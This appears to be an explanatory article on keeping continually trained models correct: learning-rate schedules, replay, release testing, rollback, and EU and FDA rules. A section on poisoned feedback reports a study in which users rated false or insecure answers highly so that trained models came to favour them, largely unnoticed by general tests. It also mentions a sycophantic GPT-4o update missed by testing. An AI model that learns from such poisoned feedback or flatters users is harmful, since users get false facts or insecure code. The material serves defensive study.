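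*Thomson* (2026) describes another open-ended schedule for continual pretraining, with a rate proportional to 1/√n followed by a linear decay over the last 20% of training. The developer can extend the main phase without redesigning the schedule, but because the rate keeps falling, the model would eventually lag behind steady drift. Developers can also train a model at a constant rate and average its weights over time. According to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), this can match the efficiency of cosine decay, particularly with large batches. The method closely resembles Polyak–Ruppert averaging but gives recent weights more influence.

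### Why the learning rate is not the real step

All these schedules set the nominal learning rate, but the actual step also depends on recent gradients, because Adam divides each correction by their typical size. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller and stays that way, the steps shrink at first but soon return to their former size.

A sudden change in the data has the opposite effect. Suppose a parameter's gradients have had a typical size of 1, and new feedback raises this to 10. If the current gradient has a weight of 0.001, as in the earlier example, Adam's average of squared gradients rises only to 1.099 at first. Without momentum, the step size is about 9.5 times the learning rate on the first update and still about 1.25 times after 1,000 updates. The largest steps therefore come just after the change, when they can do the most damage to old skills.

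Clearing Adam's running averages at the start of a round causes a different problem. The first gradient is divided by its own size, so every parameter moves by the full learning rate in a direction determined by one noisy batch. Developers reduce this effect with a warm-up, which starts with very small learning rates while the averages build up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a warm-up typically lasts 3–10% of the steps in fine-tuning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cleared the averages and repeated the warm-up for each language, so outdated averages do not explain the plasticity loss they found.

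The effect of a learning rate also depends on the size of the weights. In a normalised network, larger weights make the gradients smaller. Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradients, but a step of the same size turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle. If the weights double, a constant learning rate has about half its former effect. To use the best step size for a given speed of drift, a developer would have to measure how much each update changes the model's outputs and adjust the learning rate to match.

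### Replay, resets and reference penalties

Replay mixes old data into each new round. It was the most effective measure in the experiment with English text and code, but it requires the developer to keep the old data, and old preference labels can become outdated. Marek and colleagues instead penalised changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated itself, which nearly eliminated forgetting even at high learning rates. The method worked less well for a model with little spare capacity, because it could absorb new information only by overwriting old knowledge.

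*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest model answer a small set of old prompts, then trains it again on the answers that score well. This reduced forgetting more than ordinary replay, which was already a strong method. However, if a flawed reward model scores the answers, this method could preserve the wrong ones.

Resets address the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces the least useful units with new random ones. The new units start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them doesn't disturb the network's current output. In the experiment with growing numbers of image classes, the method replaced about one unit in the last 512-unit layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights also helped in many of the experiments, while Adam made plasticity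 loss worse. The simplest reset is to retrain from an early checkpoint, as Wolf and colleagues did with their reward models, but the developer must pay for the repeated training.

A reference penalty, such as the KL penalty in RLHF, can reduce forgetting, but if the reference never changes, it also limits how closely the model can track a changing target. Suppose the best value of a parameter starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 per round, and each round the developer minimises the sum of the parameter's squared distances from this best value and from a fixed reference of 0. The parameter always ends up halfway between the two, so after 50 rounds the best value is 5 and the parameter is 2.5.

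*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses a moving reference instead, and limits how much the model's output distribution changes at each iteration. In the example, if the reference is the previous round's model, each round closes half of the remaining gap, which is equivalent to a constant step size of ½, and the lag settles at 0.1. The moving reference keeps each update small, but after 50 rounds the model is at about 4.9, far from where it started.

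## How can a system that never stops learning be checked and corrected?

A developer can keep checking and correcting a system that never stops learning, but the step size affects how long each check stays valid, and none stays valid indefinitely. Larger constant steps make existing mistakes easier to correct than small steps do, but they also leave the model more exposed to bad feedback and attacks.

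### A hundred bad observations

Suppose an estimate of a mean is based on 10,000 valid observations. An attacker or a logging error then adds 100 observations that all equal the same false value, after which valid observations resume. The table shows how far the estimate has moved from the true mean towards the false value, ignoring noise.

| Time | Running average (step 1/n) | Constant step of 0.01 |
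|---|---|---|
| After the 100 bad observations | 1.0% | 63% |
| After 230 more honest ones | 0.97% | 6% |
| After 1,000 more honest ones | 0.90% | 0.003% |

A burst of corrupted observations barely shifts the running average, but the average recovers very slowly. The burst shifts the constant-step estimate far more, but its effect there fades faster. After about 420 uncorrupted observations, less of the effect remains in the constant-step estimate than in the running average.

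The same arithmetic applies when the old data are wrong and the new data are right. If the first 10,000 ratings came from a faulty process and the developer supplies 100 careful corrections, the running average moves 1% of the way to the right answer and the constant-step estimate moves 63%. The developer would need about 17,000 corrections to move the running average that far. The update rule doesn't distinguish corrections from attacks, so no step size can make the estimate respond to corrections but not to attacks.

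A test result also goes out of date faster with a constant step than with a running average. Suppose the developer tests the estimate after the 10,000th observation. With a constant step of 0.01, the tested value makes up half of the estimate after 69 more observations, while with the running average this takes another 10,000.

A test result can go out of date even under a Robbins–Monro schedule. If each correction has length at most G before it is multiplied by the step size, steps of 1/n allow the parameters to move by up to about 0.69G each time the number of observations doubles. The total movement has no fixed limit, because the steps sum to infinity. A test result can also go out of date when the parameters do not change, if users begin to ask for different things.

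### Bounds that hold at all times at once

The earlier bounds on tracking error apply at a time the developer chooses in advance. In practice, developers look at results as they come in and release a version when it looks good, which can invalidate such a bound. Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar (2025), in *Time-uniform concentration bounds for iterative algorithms*, prove bounds that hold at every time simultaneously, so they remain valid whenever the developer stops, and for whatever reason.

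For stochastic gradient descent on a loss with curvature of at least m, they use the step size 1/(m(n + 32)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance from the target is then at most

1008 (B²/m²) × (log(1/δ) + 2 log log(n + 9)) / (n + 32)

for every n from 1 onwards, where B limits the length of both the gradients and the noise.

The bound contains a double logarithm because it has to hold over an endless run. In outline, the proof splits the run into stages of increasing length and allows the k-th stage a share of the risk proportional to 1/k². The shares have a finite sum, so the total risk stays below δ. A smaller share of risk requires a wider bound, but only by about 2 log k, and there are only about log n stages up to time n, which gives the double logarithm. With δ = 5%, the sum in brackets is 8.2 after a million corrections and 9.6 after a trillion.

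The constant 1008 matters more. Under these assumptions the squared distance never exceeds B²/m², so the bound adds no information until about the 7,400th correction. After a million corrections the bound is 0.008 B²/m², about 130 times as large as the one Pham and colleagues prove for a single chosen time with almost the same step sizes.

The result also requires a fixed target, independent samples and parameters that stay within a fixed region. For some non-convex problems, it also requires the parameters to start close to the target. Pham and colleagues give an example that meets the other conditions but has a 10% chance of keeping an error of 1 forever.

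*Concentration and Mean-Square Bounds for Contractive Stochastic Approximation* (2026) relaxes one assumption by letting the noise grow with the size of the estimate. But to keep large errors as unlikely as they would be under a normal distribution, the developer must first choose the acceptable risk δ and then set the step sizes based on it.

None of these theorems covers a constant step size with a drifting target. For that case, a developer can start from the single-time bound of Cutler and colleagues and allow the k-th release a risk of δ/(k(k + 1)). These risks add up to at most δ, however many releases follow. With δ = 5%, the part of the bound that comes from noise and drift is 4.7 times as large at the 1,750th release as it would be for a single release, and 7.9 times as large at the millionth. The original assumptions still apply, and they rule out a full neural network.

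### Tests for change

A developer can also use small steps while nothing seems to change and switch to larger ones when a test detects a change. Suppose the observations have a standard deviation of 1. The developer compares the average of each block of 100 new observations with a reference value from the last review, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.4, which is four standard errors.

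- If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 1.6 million observations.
- If the mean jumps by 1, the first full block almost certainly raises the alarm.
- If the mean moves by only 0.2, an alarm takes about 4,400 observations on average.

After an alarm, the developer can restart the running average from the latest block. The estimate is then within about 0.1 of the new mean after 100 observations, instead of lagging behind it for tens of thousands.

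However, the 100 bad observations in the earlier example would also trigger this alarm if the false target were 1 away from the true mean. An automatic restart would then move the estimate all the way to the false target instead of 1% of the way. Before increasing the step size, the developer should therefore collect evidence an attacker could not have supplied, such as fresh labels from known annotators. The test also assumes that observations are independent, so if weekend users differ from weekday users, it will raise alarms every week.

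### Limits on each release

A developer can limit how much a model changes per release even if the loss isn't convex. The developer should measure the change in the model's answers, because a small change in parameters can produce a large change in behaviour. If the KL divergence between two versions' answers to a prompt is at most 0.0002, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any type of answer to that prompt can rise by at most 1 percentage point.

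Small changes can still add up. About 140 such releases could raise the probability of a type of answer from 1% to 99%. With a release every five hours, as in Composer's training, that would take about four weeks. The limit gives the developer time to notice a problem but doesn't prevent it. Measuring the change from a fixed, approved version would limit the total, but the system would then track users' preferences less closely.

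An average over many prompts can also hide large changes on a few. If one prompt in 10,000 has a divergence of 2 and the others have none, the average divergence is 0.0002. A divergence of 2 can raise an answer's probability from 14% to 100%.

### Testing before release

Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release. Such a test can provide a guarantee without any theory of how the model learns. A version that fails on 0.1% of requests would pass 3,000 independent tests without a failure about 5% of the time. That may be acceptable for a single release, but continual training produces many candidates. If every round produced such a version, one would pass after 20 rounds on average, or about four days at Composer's pace.

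The developer needs about 10,500 tests per round to keep the chance of releasing any such version below 5% over 1,750 rounds. To keep the chance below 5% forever, the developer can divide the risk among releases as before, which raises the number of tests to about 17,900 at the 1,750th round and 30,600 at the millionth. This guarantee holds for any step size, any network and any drift in training, because it concerns only the finished version.

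The guarantee holds only if the test requests are fresh, so that training cannot adapt to them, and resemble what users will ask. The test must also be able to detect failures. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy, so more tests of the same kind would not have detected it.

A rule that allows no failures is also too strict. A much better version, which fails on only 0.01% of requests, would still fail at least one of 10,500 tests about 65% of the time. A practical rule has to allow a few failures and require more tests to compensate.

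### Rollback

If a bad version gets through, the developer can restore an earlier one. In the example with a constant step of 0.01, restoring the estimate from before the burst removes the entire 63% shift at once. But the developer has to know when the burst began. Restoring a version from the middle of it would keep part of the shift, and going back further than necessary would discard honest feedback.

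Restoring the model doesn't remove the 100 bad observations from the stored feedback, so they will affect the model again if the developer later retrains on all of it. The developer can subtract them exactly from a running average, but for a neural network the straightforward method is to retrain without them from a checkpoint that predates them.

Rollback also can't undo the model's influence on its users. If people have become used to the bad version's answers, their feedback on the restored version will reflect that. And if preferences have drifted since the earlier version's release, the restored model will already be out of date.

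### Poisoned feedback

In the burst example, 100 bad observations among 10,000 good ones move the running average only 1% of the way toward the bad value. Language models can be much more vulnerable. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who, like any other user, can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attackers prompted a model so that it sometimes made false statements, and rated those answers positively. The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter models on this feedback mixed with ordinary feedback.

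In one test, the attackers promoted false financial news. The model chose the false statement in 34% of multiple-choice questions without poisoned ratings, and in 73% with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not on their share of the data.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that most clean feedback concerns other subjects, so it doesn't cancel the effect of the poisoned ratings. In the burst example, every honest observation measured the same mean. But if none of the 10,000 clean ratings concerns the subject of the attack, the attackers supply all the feedback on that subject, despite supplying only 1% of the total. More general feedback gives little protection against this.

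The attack was weaker when the model had to write its own answers. The table gives results for 2,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned.

| Aim of the attack | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 65% poisoned (5% before) | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81% poisoned | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% poisoned | 60% poisoned |

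In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of open-ended answers were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do, such as writing insecure code, than to make it assert something new.

Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a release test of general ability would have missed the attack. The experiments used small open models and simulated feedback, and Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. Most of the results also come from one training method. With direct preference optimisation, the reported effects were about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers.

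An attack that never stops has the same effect as the persistent bias discussed earlier. If attackers supply 1% of all observations of a mean indefinitely, both a running average and a constant-step estimate end up, on average, 1% of the way to the false target. A developer can reduce that share by limiting each account's influence. If 100 ratings on one subject from a single account count as one, they move an average of 10,000 honest ratings about 0.01% of the way to the false target instead of 1%. An attacker with 100 accounts can get around this limit.

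Researchers have also begun to compute worst-case guarantees against attackers who adapt to the model as it learns. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) does this for a simple reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and correctness. Such guarantees are easier to obtain when ratings have a limited range, as they do in that experiment, because a single rating with no limit could move even a running average by any amount.

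### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has specific provisions for systems that continue to learn after release, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include many medical devices and systems for screening job applicants, but usually not general chatbots or code editors.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, in the version online before an amendment of July 2026, requires developers of these systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any that remain. It also requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, consistent performance throughout the system's life and, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness.

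The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule's purpose, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

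The two articles have different starting dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 15. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The amendment changed only paragraph 3 of Article 43 and left the rule on changes determined in advance as it was. It did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so the article began to apply on 2 August 2026, the general date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rule will have little practical effect until the requirements that a conformity assessment checks also apply.

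A high-risk system already on the market when those requirements take effect generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amended provision does not specify whether continued training counts as such a change.

Neither article requires convergence. The closest requirement is consistent performance, which concerns what the system does rather than whether its parameters settle. A system with a constant step size could meet this requirement by keeping its tracking error within limits. If preferences drift, a system with Robbins–Monro steps could fail it, because its accuracy would decline while its parameters barely moved. A system could also converge to the kind of biased result that the rule on feedback loops is meant to prevent.

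It is less clear how a provider can determine changes in advance when they depend on data nobody has seen yet. The provider can't list future parameters, but could specify the training procedure, the tests each version must pass and limits on its behaviour. A Robbins–Monro schedule alone would not be enough, because it doesn't limit how far the parameters can move in total.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses an employer that regularly retrains a recruitment system on the last twelve months of applications. Each retraining uses the same kind of data, but the system's performance may shift between demographic groups, and it is unclear whether the retraining counts as a "substantial modification" under the Act. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

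In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and its scores feed into systems that advise on anaesthesia and raise alarms after the operation. An update makes the first system more accurate and stays within its approved plan. But the scores are now distributed differently from those the other systems were tested on, so those systems may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. Approving each system's changes separately can miss this kind of failure.

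The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices. Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan when they first apply to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

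- a description of the planned changes,
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and
- an assessment of their effects.

The methods in the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. FDA slides on the 2025 version add that the manufacturer should assess the changes collectively as well as individually. A collective assessment could catch small updates that each look harmless but add up to a large change.

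The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that follows its authorised plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. The plan must include performance requirements for the changes.

These rules do not require convergence either. The FDA looks for a reasonable assurance that the device remains safe and effective after each planned change. This standard resembles a release test combined with limits on what may change, and a manufacturer could meet it with a model whose parameters never settle. It suits models updated in distinct versions better than models that change after every observation, because each version is a fixed model that the manufacturer can test.

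In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring and control of changes afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Its suggestions include repeating benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output.

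The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out a gap in the existing quality rules, which require new checks after release when the design changes. A generative model's performance can drift even when its design stays the same. In the Chatbot Arena data, for example, users rejected both answers more often over time, although the models had not changed. Periodic testing would cover this case because it happens on a schedule, whether or not the manufacturer has changed the device.
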